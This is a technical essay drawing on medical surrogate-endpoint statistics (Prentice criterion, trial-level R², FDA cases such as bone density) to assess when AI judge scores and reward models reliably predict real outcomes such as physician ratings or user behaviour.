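Among patients whose arrhythmia persists, the drug appears to greatly increase deaths, although it has no direct effect on survival. Without the drug, 99% of these patients are of a type that does well with or without an arrhythmia. With the drug, 90% are of a type that dies if the arrhythmia persists. Patient type is a *common cause* of the surrogate and the outcome. The test correctly shows that the surrogate is unreliable here, but a researcher could easily misunderstand why. In other cases, a common cause can hide a direct effect, so the surrogate passes the test when it should fail.

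The difficulty of the question is an obvious common cause of the grader's scores and the physicians' ratings. Suppose the old version got low scores mainly for omitting minor details in answers to easy questions, and the new version gets them mainly on emergencies. Physicians may then rate the two versions' low-scoring answers differently just because the questions differ. The developer should therefore compare equally scored answers within each type of question.

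Frangakis and Rubin proposed a more radical solution, known as *principal stratification*. They group patients by two surrogate values, the one each patient would have with the treatment and the one the same patient would have without it. The treatment cannot alter this pair of values, so patients within a group are comparable. As Yin and colleagues explain, a good surrogate in this framework has a property called *causal necessity*, meaning that a treatment that doesn't affect a patient's surrogate doesn't affect the outcome either. With $S(1)$ and $S(0)$ for the surrogate with and without treatment, and $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ for the outcome, an average version of this requirement is

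$$\mathbb{E}[\,Y(1) - Y(0) \mid S(1) = S(0) = s\,] = 0 \quad\text{for every } s.$$

Doctors never see both values for the same patient. Molenberghs points out that researchers cannot learn from the data how the two are correlated, so they have to make assumptions and test how much the answer depends on them.

Developers can see both versions' answers to the same question and have the judge score each one. They can pick out the questions on which the score stayed the same and ask physicians to compare the answers. If physicians prefer the old answers to these questions, the judge is missing something, and reading the pairs may show what it is. A model can answer the same question differently each time, so two scores may match by chance. Averaging the scores of several answers to each question helps.

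Meeting the principal-stratification criterion does not guarantee that the score predicts the outcome. Yin and colleagues' drug meets the criterion because it does nothing to patients whose arrhythmia it doesn't alter, yet it lowers overall survival. Yin and colleagues also cite counterexamples by Pearl and Bareinboim in which a surrogate meets the criterion but is useless for prediction, or predicts well but fails the criterion. Comparing equally scored pairs is better for finding what a judge misses than for certifying the judge.

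### A higher average score and worse answers

Even a judge that meets the Prentice criterion exactly can mislead a developer who looks only at the average score. Suppose a judge scores medical answers from 0 to 10. Physicians reject every answer that scores 2, because it misses an emergency, and accept every answer that scores 5 (plain but safe) or 9 (thorough). Before a training run, every answer scores 5. Afterward, half score 2 and half score 9, so the average rises to 5.5 even though physicians now reject half the answers.

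| | Score 2 (rejected) | Score 5 (accepted) | Score 9 (accepted) | Average score | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0% | 100% | 0% | 5.0 | 100% |
| After | 50% | 0% | 50% | 5.5 | 50% |

The average score rises by half a point while the share of acceptable answers halves. All four of Prentice's conditions hold. The change affects both the scores and the ratings, the score predicts the rating, and once we know an answer's score, knowing which version wrote it doesn't help predict its rating. The harm shows up in the individual scores but not in their average, because a gain of four points on one answer outweighs a loss of three on another.

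Prentice saw a milder form of this problem and excluded treatments whose effects on the surrogate are "exactly compensatory", meaning that they change the surrogate but leave the average risk unchanged. Buyse and Molenberghs construct such a case using a surrogate with three levels, at which 20%, 50% and 80% of patients have the outcome. The treatment moves patients from the middle level to both ends, but 56% of all patients have the outcome with or without it. They also show that this cannot happen when the surrogate has only two values. A pass/fail score therefore avoids this failure, although it makes the Prentice criterion harder to meet.

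Statisticians have worked out conditions that rule out the surrogate paradox in general. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) states them in terms of probabilities and *Efficient Testing Using Surrogate Information* (2025) in terms of averages. For a judge, they are:

- A higher score never predicts a worse outcome.
- The whole distribution of scores shifts upward. For every possible score, the share of answers above it is at least as large after the change as before.
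- At any given score, answers from the new version are on average at least as good as answers from the old one.

The proof is short. Let $m_0(s)$ and $m_1(s)$ be the average outcome at score $s$ before and after the change, and let $S_0$ and $S_1$ be the scores of the two versions. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[Y_1] = \mathbb{E}[m_1(S_1)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[m_0(S_1)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[m_0(S_0)] = \mathbb{E}[Y_0].$$

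The first inequality holds because the new answers are at least as good at every score. The second holds because the scores have shifted upward and higher scores never go with worse outcomes. The Prentice criterion makes $m_1$ and $m_0$ equal, so a judge that meets it needs only the two conditions about the scores. The training run above breaks the condition that the scores shift upward, because the share of answers scoring above 2 falls from 100% to 50%, even though the share scoring above 5 rises from 0% to 50%.

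A developer can check the distribution without human ratings by plotting the share of answers above each score for both versions and looking for places where the lines cross. The low end needs particular attention, and detecting changes there takes many questions. If the share of very low scores doubles from 1% to 2%, the developer needs about 2,300 questions for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. With 500 questions, the expected increase is from five answers to ten, which could easily be chance.

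To check that higher scores never predict worse outcomes, the developer can group physician-rated answers by score and see whether the average rating ever drops as the score rises. A random sample may contain very few low-scoring answers, so it helps to have physicians rate extra ones. Comparing the versions at each score requires ratings of answers from both. In the example above, the two versions have no scores in common, so more ratings would not show whether they differ at the same score.

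*Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025) notes that such conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a change can violate them and still be an improvement. It also notes that researchers can check them only in a study that measured the outcome, which the new study does not do. One condition, the upward shift in scores, involves only the surrogate, so a developer can check it for every new change. But the developer has to assume that the relation between scores and ratings still holds.

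Many real changes will improve some answers and worsen others, so the lines will cross. The developer can then calibrate the scores to physicians' ratings, as Persson and colleagues do, and compare the calibrated averages. In the example, a score of 2 becomes 0 and scores of 5 and 9 both become 1, so the average falls from 1 to 0.5, as it should. Calibration works only if the Prentice criterion holds.

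The conditions also protect only against harm on average. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) shows that criteria of this kind cannot rule out harm to individuals. One criterion it discusses, from VanderWeele, requires scores to shift upward within every group that shares the same background characteristics. A developer can check for this shift among questions about children, pregnancy or emergencies, and can also count how many individual questions got a worse answer than before.

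### A judge that is less accurate on one version

A judge's errors do no harm to a comparison if they affect both versions in the same way. Schultzberg works out what happens when they don't. Let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be the true shares of good answers before and after a change. With sensitivity $Se$ now meaning the share of *good* answers that the judge passes, and specificity $Sp$ the share of bad ones that it fails, the pass rate of version $a$ is

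$$\tilde p_a = Se_a\, p_a + (1 - Sp_a)(1 - p_a).$$

If sensitivity and specificity are the same for both versions, subtracting one pass rate from the other gives

$$\tilde p_1 - \tilde p_0 = (Se + Sp - 1)(p_1 - p_0).$$

With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, the multiplier is 0.85, so a true improvement of 2.0 percentage points appears as 1.7. The judge understates every effect by 15%, but it never turns an improvement into a decline, and dividing by 0.85 recovers the true size.

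Now let the judge's sensitivity differ by $\eta_e$ on the new version and its specificity by $\eta_p$. Putting $Se_1 = Se_0 + \eta_e$ and $Sp_1 = Sp_0 + \eta_p$ into the pass rates adds two terms:

$$\tilde p_1 - \tilde p_0 = (Se_0 + Sp_0 - 1)(p_1 - p_0) + \eta_e\, p_1 - \eta_p (1 - p_1).$$

This accounts for Schultzberg's earlier example, in which the share of good answers rose from 63% to 65% but the pass rate fell. With sensitivity three points lower on the new version, the measured effect is

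$$0.85 \times 2.0 - 3 \times 0.65 = 1.70 - 1.95 = -0.25 \text{ points}.$$

A loss of 2.6 points in sensitivity would have hidden the entire improvement. Judge errors can also create an apparent improvement when the answers are no better. If the share of good answers stays at 65% but the judge's specificity falls by five points because the new version's bad answers sound more authoritative, the pass rate rises by 1.75 points.

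The extra terms do not depend on the number of questions, so asking more questions does not reduce them. In another of Schultzberg's examples, the true improvement is 1.6 points and the judge is again three points less sensitive to the new version. With 1,000 questions per version, the measured effect is negative 58% of the time. By the same formula, it would be negative about 99% of the time with 100,000 questions per version.

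One possible cause of unequal accuracy is that the judge gives higher scores to writing like its own, so developers should be especially wary when the new version comes from a different model or was trained on the judge's outputs. A new prompt may be less risky, but any change to how answers sound could have the same effect.

If a developer can only put a limit on how much the judge's sensitivity and specificity differ between versions, the true effect lies within a range. With a limit of three points and a measured effect of −0.25, the range is from

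$$\frac{-0.25 - 3}{0.85} = -3.8 \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{-0.25 + 3}{0.85} = 3.2 \text{ points},$$

so the developer cannot tell whether the change helped. A measured gain would have to exceed three points to rule out a true effect of zero or less.

To narrow the limit, the developer would need human labels on answers from *both* versions. Many validation studies have labels only for the old version, which can't be used to measure the difference. Measuring a difference in sensitivity to within one point would take about 7,000 good answers from each version, or more than 21,000 labelled answers in total. With that many labels, physicians' verdicts alone would give a fairly precise comparison of the two versions, and the judge would only make it more precise.

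Equal accuracy is a different requirement from the Prentice criterion, and an imperfect judge usually cannot meet both when answers improve. In Schultzberg's example with equal accuracy, 15.2% of the old version's answers that the judge fails are good, compared with 16.4% of the new version's, because the new version writes more good answers. The version therefore still helps predict whether an answer is good once we know the verdict, so the criterion fails. The proportion explained is only about 0.69, but the measured effect is always exactly 85% of the true one, so the judge is still a good way to compare versions.

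Schultzberg proves that noise in individual scores can make the Prentice criterion fail for every change, even when each change's effect on the score equals its effect on the outcome. The criterion can also hold for every change when the two effects are unrelated. In Schultzberg's example of this, each change raises the score by one or two points and moves the outcome up or down by one. The example is extreme, because higher scores go with worse outcomes for half of the changes. But a developer who has tested the criterion on only one change has no evidence about how much the relation between score and outcome varies from one change to the next.

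## Predicting real effects from past changes

One training run gives a single pair of effects, one on the judge's average score and one on physicians' average rating. Suppose a run raised the score by 0.10 and the rating by 0.04, and the next run raises the score by 0.05. The rating will rise by 0.02 if the two effects are always proportional. A developer cannot tell from one run whether they are proportional, or even whether they usually have the same sign. Answering either question requires many past runs with both effects measured.

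Medical statisticians came to the same conclusion. Most of their early methods for validating surrogates used data from a single trial, which Bujkiewicz and colleagues consider a significant limitation. Researchers now prefer *meta-analysis*, which combines many trials and treats each one as a data point. They check whether the trials with the largest effects on the surrogate also had the largest effects on the outcome.

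### Association across patients and across trials

In 2000, Marc Buyse, Geert Molenberghs and colleagues proposed a model that estimates two associations at once. For patient $j$ in trial $i$, let $W_{ij}$ be 1 if the patient got the treatment and 0 otherwise. The surrogate $S$ and the outcome $Y$ are

$$S_{ij} = \mu_i + \alpha_i W_{ij} + e_{ij}, \qquad Y_{ij} = \nu_i + \beta_i W_{ij} + u_{ij}.$$

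Here $\mu_i$ and $\nu_i$ are the averages in the trial's comparison group, and $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ are the treatment's effects on the surrogate and the outcome. What is left over for each patient is $e_{ij}$ and $u_{ij}$. The model gives two squared correlations:

$$R^2_{\text{indiv}} = \text{Corr}(e_{ij}, u_{ij})^2, \qquad R^2_{\text{trial}} = \text{Corr}(\alpha_i, \beta_i)^2.$$

The full version also uses $\mu_i$ to help predict $\beta_i$. The individual-level $R^2$ is high if patients who do better than average on the surrogate also do better than average on the outcome. The trial-level $R^2$ is high if the effect on the surrogate predicts the effect on the outcome. For graders, each change corresponds to a trial and each answer to a patient. A judge can have a high individual-level $R^2$ because it gives better answers higher scores, and still have a trial-level $R^2$ near zero.

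The effects measured in real trials are estimates, so some of their scatter is sampling error. An ordinary regression that gives every trial equal weight ignores this, and Bujkiewicz and colleagues call it unsuitable for evaluating surrogates. Weighting the trials by how precisely they measured the outcome helps, but still treats the effect on the surrogate as exact. Bujkiewicz, Thompson and colleagues (2015) warn in *Uncertainty in the Bayesian meta-analysis of normally distributed surrogate endpoints* that a model that leaves out some of the uncertainty can make overoptimistic predictions.

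### Breast tumours that disappeared before surgery

Some patients with operable breast cancer take drugs before their operation. If a pathologist finds no cancer in the tissue the surgeon removes, the patient has had a *pathological complete response*. Doctors learn this soon after the operation, but a recurrence may take years to appear.

*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) discusses an analysis of 12 randomised trials with 11,955 patients. At any given time, patients with a complete response had a 56% lower rate of recurrence, progression or death than the others. Yet the trial-level $R^2$ was only 0.03 (95% confidence interval 0 to 0.25), so how much a treatment increased complete responses was almost no help in predicting how much it would delay recurrence.

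The most likely explanation is a common cause. Some patients have a better outlook whatever treatment they get, so their tumours disappear more often and come back less often. Researchers can adjust for the risk factors they know about, but not for the rest. Question difficulty can also act as a common cause, raising the agreement between a judge and physicians.

Buyse and colleagues emphasise another explanation, which applies even to a perfect surrogate. Doctors act on the result, so patients whose cancer has not disappeared may get more aggressive treatment after surgery, and if this works, they partly catch up. The same would happen in a medical chatbot that sends low-scoring answers to a nurse for rewriting. A new version with fewer low scores would help users less than we would expect from the scores, because the nurse was already correcting most of the bad answers.

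Critics pointed out that the analysis included only 12 trials, compared very different treatments, and mixed molecular subtypes of the disease. These are fair objections to treating 0.03 as a precise figure. Some critics also argued that the association among patients was enough to accept the surrogate. Buyse and colleagues reject this because an association among patients isn't evidence about treatments, even if the trial-level analysis is flawed. The FDA accepts complete response for accelerated approval but still requires evidence of long-term benefit for full approval.

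A later surrogate in breast cancer, *disease-free survival*, did much better. It is the time from surgery until the cancer returns or the patient dies. In eight trials of drugs against HER2-positive tumours, with 21,480 patients, its correlation with overall survival was 0.90 among patients. The trial-level $R^2$ was 0.85 (0.67 to 1.00), after the researchers excluded one outlying trial. A fifth of these patients have a recurrence or die within about 6 years, while a fifth die within about 13 years, so this surrogate could halve the length of a trial.

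### Progression-free survival

How well progression-free survival predicts overall survival depends on the cancer and on the treatments available. In advanced colorectal cancer, Buyse and colleagues report a trial-level $R^2$ of 0.98 from ten trials, conducted when patients had few other drugs to turn to after their cancer progressed. A more recent analysis of 22 trials found 0.46. By then, patients had more treatments available after progression, so their survival depended less on when the first treatment stopped working.

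A judge's record can go out of date in the same way. If users of a medical chatbot start checking doses with a pharmacist, dosing errors will harm fewer of them. The same improvement in the judge's score for dosing will then prevent less harm than it used to, even if the judge hasn't changed.

*Surrogate endpoints in advanced sarcoma trials* (Savina, Litière et al., 2018) pooled 14 trials with 2,846 patients. Among patients, progression-free survival over 12 months had a correlation of 0.66 with overall survival. Across trials, a weighted regression between the treatment effects on the two endpoints gave an $R^2$ of 0.33, and a model that allowed for errors in both effects gave 0.00. In the subgroup with one type of sarcoma, the second model gave 0.91, but with a confidence interval of 0 to 1. Small collections of trials often produce estimates this imprecise, and developers with a dozen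 past changes can expect them too.

Regulators have sometimes relied on the measure before anyone had checked it. Savina and colleagues note that the FDA approved pazopanib for soft-tissue sarcoma in 2012 because it delayed progression, although no study had examined the trial-level association in that disease. The FDA gave bevacizumab accelerated approval for metastatic breast cancer in 2008 on similar evidence, then withdrew it in 2011 after further trials found a smaller delay in progression than expected and no improvement in survival.

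Studies that tried to validate progression-free survival as a surrogate have also been uneven. *Progression-free survival as a surrogate for overall survival in oncology trials* (Belin, Tan and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 91 of them. Of the 47 that concluded it was a good surrogate, 24 reported a trial-level $R^2$ of at least 0.6, and 15 reported no figures that supported the conclusion by the reviewers' criteria. Three of those 15 had analysed only one trial.

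Belin and colleagues also found 39 studies that correlated levels, for example median progression-free survival with median overall survival in each group of patients. Most also correlated treatment effects, but some relied on levels alone. A correlation between levels can be high just because some trials enrolled healthier patients. Developers rely on levels in much the same way when they show that a judge ranks ten chatbots as people do, then use that judge to measure the effect of a new prompt.

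The problem goes beyond cancer. According to Bujkiewicz and colleagues, about 60% of the FDA's new drug approvals over the last two decades relied on surrogate endpoints, and recent studies found that most surrogates behind FDA approvals lacked high-level evidence of validation.

### How strong the association has to be

IQWiG, the German agency that assesses the benefit of new drugs, is the only body of its kind with a numerical minimum. *Surrogate threshold effect based on a meta-analysis* gives its rules, which use the trial-level correlation $r$ instead of its square:

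- If the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for $r$ is above 0.85, the surrogate is valid, provided that the trials themselves are reliable.
- If the upper end is below 0.7, the surrogate is not validated.
- In between, the agency uses the surrogate threshold effect.

The upper cut-off is very hard to meet. By a standard approximation that ignores noise in the effects, an observed correlation of 0.95 would need 15 trials to meet it, and a correlation of 0.90 would need 86. Even disease-free survival in HER2-positive breast cancer falls just short, because the lower end of its interval is an $R^2$ of 0.67, or a correlation of 0.82. A review with the same title as IQWiG's report, *Surrogate endpoints in oncology*, calls the cut-offs arbitrary.

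The *surrogate threshold effect* is the smallest effect on the surrogate from which a benefit on the outcome can be predicted at a stated level of risk. To find it, researchers fit a line through past trials and draw a *prediction interval* around it, which shows where the outcome effect of a new trial is likely to fall. The threshold is the point at which the whole interval lies on the side of benefit. Suppose that in past training runs, ratings rose on average by 0.6 times the rise in the judge's score, and that individual runs scattered around this line with a standard deviation of 0.02. If we accept a 5% risk of being wrong and treat the line as known exactly, the threshold $s$ is

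$$0.6\,s = 1.645 \times 0.02, \quad\text{so}\quad s \approx 0.055.$$

A run that raises the score by 0.08 exceeds the threshold, but one that raises it by 0.03 doesn't. Because the new run's effect on the score is itself uncertain, IQWiG's *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* (2011) requires the lower confidence limit of that effect, not just the estimate, to exceed the threshold.

The guidance for England's assessment agency focuses on predictions and their uncertainty instead of a minimum correlation, with good reason. A correlation depends on how much the past effects varied, as well as on how well the surrogate predicts. In the example, the trial-level $R^2$ would be 0.69 if the runs' effects on the score had a standard deviation of 0.05, but 0.26 if the standard deviation were 0.02. The line, the scatter around it and the threshold of 0.055 would be the same in both cases, although estimating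 the line would take more runs if their effects were more alike. An agency with a minimum $R^2$ of 0.6 would accept the judge in the first case and reject it in the second.

A prediction interval shows the size and direction of the predicted effect, so a developer can compare the predicted gain with the harm a wrong decision would cause. An $R^2$ alone doesn't allow this comparison.

### Bone density returns

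Bone density became a model of how to validate a surrogate, which few people would have expected after the fluoride trials. In 2013, an international group of academics began SABRE, the Study to Advance Bone Mineral Density as a Regulatory Endpoint. According to IFP, the think tank that published *Proxy Praxis*, the project gathered individual data on more than 150,000 participants from 50 randomised trials. It needed no new measurements, but the data belonged to many companies and research groups, and some datasets had changed owners. Gathering and analysing the data took until 2018, and the FDA did not decide until 2025. The whole project cost about $2 million, whereas a single trial that counts fractures often costs more than $500 million.

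Vilaca, Schini and colleagues (2024), in *The relationship between treatment-related changes in total hip BMD*, analysed the 22 placebo-controlled trials with suitable data, which had 122,235 participants. For each trial they calculated how much more bone density at the hip had changed with the drug than with placebo, and how much the drug had reduced fractures. With bone density measured after 24 months, which 14 or 15 of the trials had done, the results were:

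| Type of fracture | Trial-level $R^2$ (95% interval) | Surrogate threshold effect |
|---|---|---|
| Spine, seen on X-ray | 0.73 (0.33–0.84) | 1.43% |
| Hip | 0.41 (0.02–0.65) | 3.07% |
| Outside the spine | 0.53 (0.11–0.72) | 2.13% |
| All clinical fractures | 0.71 (0.32–0.83) | 2.04% |

A drug that raises hip bone density by 2.5 percentage points more than placebo would be expected to reduce spinal fractures, but that increase falls below the threshold for predicting fewer hip fractures. A developer may likewise find that a judge's score predicts physicians' average rating but not the rate of dangerous advice, and should work out a separate threshold for each outcome.

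None of these results would pass IQWiG's test on correlation alone. Even the best, for spinal fractures, has a lower limit of only 0.57. But the FDA had evidence beyond the correlations. *Rethinking bone quality after FDA qualification of total hip BMD* (Kawaguchi, 2026) describes later SABRE analyses that simulated trials of about 500 participants, in which conclusions based on bone density generally matched those based on fractures.

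On 19 December 2025, the FDA accepted bone density as a validated surrogate endpoint in phase 3 trials of treatments for postmenopausal women with osteoporosis who are at risk of fracture (FDA, 2025). Instead of fractures, companies running these trials can now use the percentage change in total hip bone density after 24 months, measured with a particular kind of X-ray scan.

The decision supports a much narrower claim than "denser bones break less". As Kawaguchi points out, it does not show that a particular woman's bone density response predicts whether she will break a bone. Drugs still need safety data, and one that works in a new way may need more evidence.

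SABRE has limited evidence on different kinds of drug. Vilaca, Lui and colleagues (2025), in *Treatment-related changes in total hip bone mineral density are applicable to trials*, conclude that bone density predicts fracture reduction regardless of how a drug works. But 17 of the 22 trials tested drugs that slow bone loss, and only two trials of other drugs had measurements at 24 months. Encouragingly, both fell on the line, and three trials that gave a bone-building drug followed by one that slows bone loss also fitted the pattern.

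No fluoride trial was among the 22. IFP considers fluoride an exception because it changes the chemistry of the bone directly, and notes that under today's standards, animal tests of bone strength would stop such a drug before it reached patients. The surrogate is safe to use partly because a separate check screens out the drugs for which it is most likely to fail. A judge may need similar protection, such as having a pharmacist review a few answers after each new kind of training run.

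### Ship, test or discard

Schultzberg turns this approach into a rule for releasing changes to AI products. His main example is a customer support agent. A judge decides whether each reply resolves the customer's problem, and the outcome is whether the problem stays resolved for seven days without the customer coming back or needing a human. The company has a log of 200 past changes, with each change's effect on the judge's pass rate and its effect on real resolutions from an A/B test.

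The log makes the judge look worse than it is, because both effects contain noise. In the example, the true effects on the score have a variance of 4 (in squared percentage points), and noise adds 1. The true effects on the outcome have a variance of 0.09, and noise adds another 0.09. If the true trial-level $R^2$ is 0.6, the one calculated from the log will be about

$$\frac{4}{4+1} \times \frac{0.09}{0.09+0.09} \times 0.6 = 0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.24.$$

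A company that saw 0.24 might discard a useful judge. To avoid this, it can calculate the noise variances from the standard errors of each test and subtract them before working out the relationship.

For a new change, the company runs only the judge and sees an effect $x$ on the score. Let $\mu_S$ and $\mu_Y$ be the average true effects of past changes on score and outcome, $V_S$ and $V_Y$ their variances, $C$ their covariance, and $\sigma^2$ the noise variance of the new measurement. If the effects follow a normal distribution, the expected effect on the outcome and the variance around it are

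$$m(x) = \mu_Y + \frac{C}{V_S+\sigma^2}\,(x-\mu_S), \qquad v = V_Y - \frac{C^2}{V_S+\sigma^2}.$$

The company ships a change if the probability that the change fails to help is at most 10%, which means $m(x)$ is at least $1.28\sqrt{v}$. It discards a change if the probability that the change helps is at most 10%, and runs an A/B test on any other change. With average past effects of 0.5 points on the score and 0.05 on the outcome, the company ships changes that raise the score by at least 2.94 points and discards those that lower it by at least 3.02. For a rise of 2.94 points, the expected gain in real resolutions is 0.28 points with a standard deviation of 0.22, so about one such change in ten would not help.

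The rule saves fewer experiments than one might hope:

| True trial-level $R^2$ | Shipping threshold | Shipped | Discarded | Still need a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.84 points | 2.6% | 0.4% | 97.0% |
| 0.6 | 2.94 points | 13.7% | 5.8% | 80.5% |
| 0.9 | 1.85 points | 27.3% | 16.0% | 56.7% |

Even with an excellent judge, more than half of the changes still need a test, because most real changes are small and the judge's score is conclusive only for large ones. Using four times as many test questions halves the noise in the new score, but this lowers the threshold only from 2.94 to 2.36 points at an $R^2$ of 0.6.

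These figures assume the company knows the true relationship, but in practice the company has to estimate it. Schultzberg simulated this with a 5% limit on the share of shipped changes that fail to help. With 100 past changes, the average share was 3.3%, but 20% of the simulated companies ended up with a rule that exceeded the limit. With 400 past changes, 6% did.

Companies' logs also have problems that more data won't fix. Many companies run an A/B test only if a change has already passed an offline check, so the log leaves out the changes that scored badly. This narrows the range of scores, and subtracting the noise can then remove more variation than the data contain. In one of Schultzberg's examples, the estimated $R^2$ is 1 when the true value is 0.6. If a company scores the same user sessions it uses to measure the outcome, a lucky sample of users improves both measured effects. When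 the errors in the two effects have a correlation of 0.5, a true $R^2$ of 0.6 appears as 0.98.

Mixing different kinds of change is even more dangerous. In another simulation, the judge predicted the effects of prompt changes well ($R^2$ of 0.72) but those of swapping the underlying model hardly at all (0.02). Pooling the two gave an $R^2$ of 0.27, which is wrong for both. Under a rule based on the pooled data and a 5% limit, 9.8% of the model swaps shipped, and 10.6% of those did not help. The right threshold for model swaps alone was 13.5 points, so nearly all of them should have gone to a test.

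The company can easily separate prompt changes from model swaps because it knows which is which, but there can also be groups that nobody has noticed. When Schultzberg drew one change in five from a hidden group with a weaker relationship, the overall $R^2$ estimate was about right (0.34 against a true 0.33), but 26% of the shipped changes failed to help, above the 10% limit. An accurate $R^2$ therefore does not make the rule safe, which is another argument against accepting a judge because it clears a minimum correlation. Audits after adoption can catch such failures.

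### The headline test

Schultzberg tried the whole procedure on real data from Upworthy, the website whose headline tests Persson and colleagues also used. He took one headline change from each of 183 tests. GPT-4o-mini rated every headline five times, from 0 to 100, for how clearly it told readers what they would get, without withholding the point to make them click. The outcome was the share of readers who clicked.

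Both effects were fairly precise, so noise should have reduced the observed $R^2$ by only about a third. Correcting for it raised $R^2$ to only 0.023. At 10% risk, the shipping threshold was 134 points, but the largest possible change is 100, so all 183 changes went to an A/B test.

This illustrates the rule well but is a poor test of AI judges, because Schultzberg had the judge rate clarity and then measured clicks, and a headline that withholds the point may well attract more clicks. Persson and colleagues had the same model predict clicks directly, and it recovered about two thirds of the average effect of turning a headline into a question. Such predictions might also do better across many kinds of headline change, but neither study tested this.

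The result is still a useful warning, because many companies have an outcome such as subscriptions and a judge that rates "helpfulness" or "quality". Averaging more ratings would not have fixed the Upworthy judge. Splitting the changes by type didn't help either. Across ten types with 9 to 27 changes each, the highest $R^2$ was 0.15, and no type showed a clear relationship between the two effects.

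### Accurate reward models and good policies

Related research compares judges instead of changes. A *reward model* is trained to score answers, usually for reinforcement learning. Benchmarks measure a reward model's output-level accuracy, which is how often it prefers the better of two answers. Developers want to know whether the reward model with the higher accuracy will train a better policy.

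In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), Frick, Li and colleagues tested which measures of a reward model predict the results of training with it. They trained a policy with each of several reward models and had people vote on the policies' answers. Reward models' accuracy on real human preferences predicted the votes better than their scores on RewardBench, an established benchmark. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues found that scores on their new benchmark closely tracked how well reward models picked the best of several answers. The scores were less reliable for reinforcement learning, where a high-scoring reward model could do badly if it was built from a different base model than the policy.

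*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), by Razin, Wang and colleagues, shows that a policy learns very slowly if the reward model gives all of its answers nearly the same score, even if the reward model ranks every pair correctly. A less accurate reward model that spreads its scores more widely can train a better policy in the same time. The best reward model for one policy may therefore not be the best for another, so a developer choosing between two should train a small policy with each and have people compare the results.

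### How many trials a developer can run

Developers seem to have a great advantage over drug researchers, because a training run can take days and a new prompt takes minutes, while a drug trial takes years. SABRE needed about five years just to gather and analyse the results of 50 existing trials. A large AI company could make 50 changes in a few weeks.

The judge's scores are easy to collect, but measuring the final outcome often takes as much work as before. Suppose the real effects of training runs on the share of answers that physicians accept have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. If physicians accept around 65% of answers, measuring each effect with a standard error of 1 point takes about 4,550 ratings per version. Thirty runs, each compared with its own starting version, would need 273,000 ratings. At ten minutes per rating, that is about 22 years of full-time work for one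 physician.

Accepting a standard error of 2 points would cut this to between five and six years, but the noise would be as large as the real variation. In Schultzberg's simulations with that much noise and a true $R^2$ of 0.5, the corrected estimate was typically off by 0.17 even with 200 changes. Developers can also rate the starting version once and reuse those ratings for every run. This nearly halves the work, but any error in the shared ratings shifts all the measured effects and the shipping threshold in the same direction.

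Companies that can measure the outcome from users' behaviour are much better placed, because they already run A/B tests and each one adds a data point with little extra work. But sometimes only a small fraction of the tests are usable. Schultzberg started with 4,873 Upworthy tests and had 183 left after removing those with faulty randomisation or too few readers.

Thirty training runs may also be less informative than thirty drug trials. If the runs all start from the same model and differ only in their training questions, they resemble thirty trials of one drug. Such runs can show whether the judge works for the next run of that kind, but not for a new training method. SABRE's 22 trials covered seven classes of drug, and it is still unclear whether the results apply to an eighth. Adding prompt changes and model swaps would make the collection more varied, but would bring back the problem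 of pooling unlike changes.

A developer with limited money for labels should therefore pick the kind of change it makes most often, define it in writing, and measure the final outcome for every change of that kind, including those the judge scored badly. Until it has measured enough changes to give a useful prediction interval, the judge's score can help decide which changes to test first.

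## Joining the links into a chain

The small judge's effects may not predict people's ratings, even if they predict the reference judge's effects and the reference judge's effects predict people's ratings. A developer might still infer that they do, because few developers can pay physicians to rate the results of dozens of changes, but many can afford to have a reference judge grade them all. The developer can then test the first link directly and rely on an existing study for the second.

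### Two good links and no chain

Suppose a developer makes four changes to the medical policy and measures how each one affects three averages:

| Change | Judge's score | Reference judge's score | Physicians' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: longer, better answers | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| B: longer, worse answers | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| C: shorter, better answers | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| D: shorter, worse answers | −1 | −1 | −1 |

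Each column adds up to zero, so we can get the correlation between two columns by adding up their products and dividing by the square root of their sums of squares multiplied together. For the judge and the reference judge, this is

$$\frac{1+0+0+1}{\sqrt{4\times 2}} = 0.71.$$

The correlation between the reference judge and the physicians is also 0.71. For the judge and the physicians, the products are +1, −1, −1 and +1, which sum to 0, so the correlation is 0.

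The judge in this example rewards only length, physicians care only about quality, and the reference judge gives equal weight to both. The reference judge therefore agrees fairly well with the judge because of length, and with physicians because of quality. A developer who released every change that raised the judge's score would release A and B, and the answers would get longer but on average no better.

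### How weak the whole can be

Let $r_1$ be the correlation between the judge's effects and the reference judge's, $r_2$ the correlation between the reference judge's effects and physicians', and $r$ the correlation between the two ends. The *partial correlation* between the ends, which adjusts for the reference judge's effects, is

$$\frac{r - r_1r_2}{\sqrt{(1-r_1^2)(1-r_2^2)}}.$$

Like any correlation, it must be between −1 and 1. Rearranging gives a range for $r$:

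$$r_1r_2 - \sqrt{(1-r_1^2)(1-r_2^2)} \;\le\; r \;\le\; r_1r_2 + \sqrt{(1-r_1^2)(1-r_2^2)}.$$

| $r_1$ | $r_2$ | Lowest possible $r$ | Product $r_1r_2$ | Highest possible $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.64 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 0.40 | −0.04 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1 |

The four changes are the worst case for two links, each with a correlation of 0.71. Changes B and C have the same effect on the reference judge's score, but the other judge ranks them in the opposite order from physicians, so the partial correlation is −1.

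Two positive links guarantee a positive whole only if $r_1r_2$ is larger than the square root. Squaring both sides and cancelling leaves

$$r_1^2 + r_2^2 > 1.$$

These squares are the trial-level $R^2$ values of the two links. If they add up to 1 or less, the links do not guarantee that the judge's effects and physicians' effects go in the same direction on average. To guarantee an $R^2$ of 0.6 across the whole chain, two equally strong links would each need an $R^2$ of about 0.89. Disease-free survival, one of the better surrogates in breast cancer, reached 0.85.

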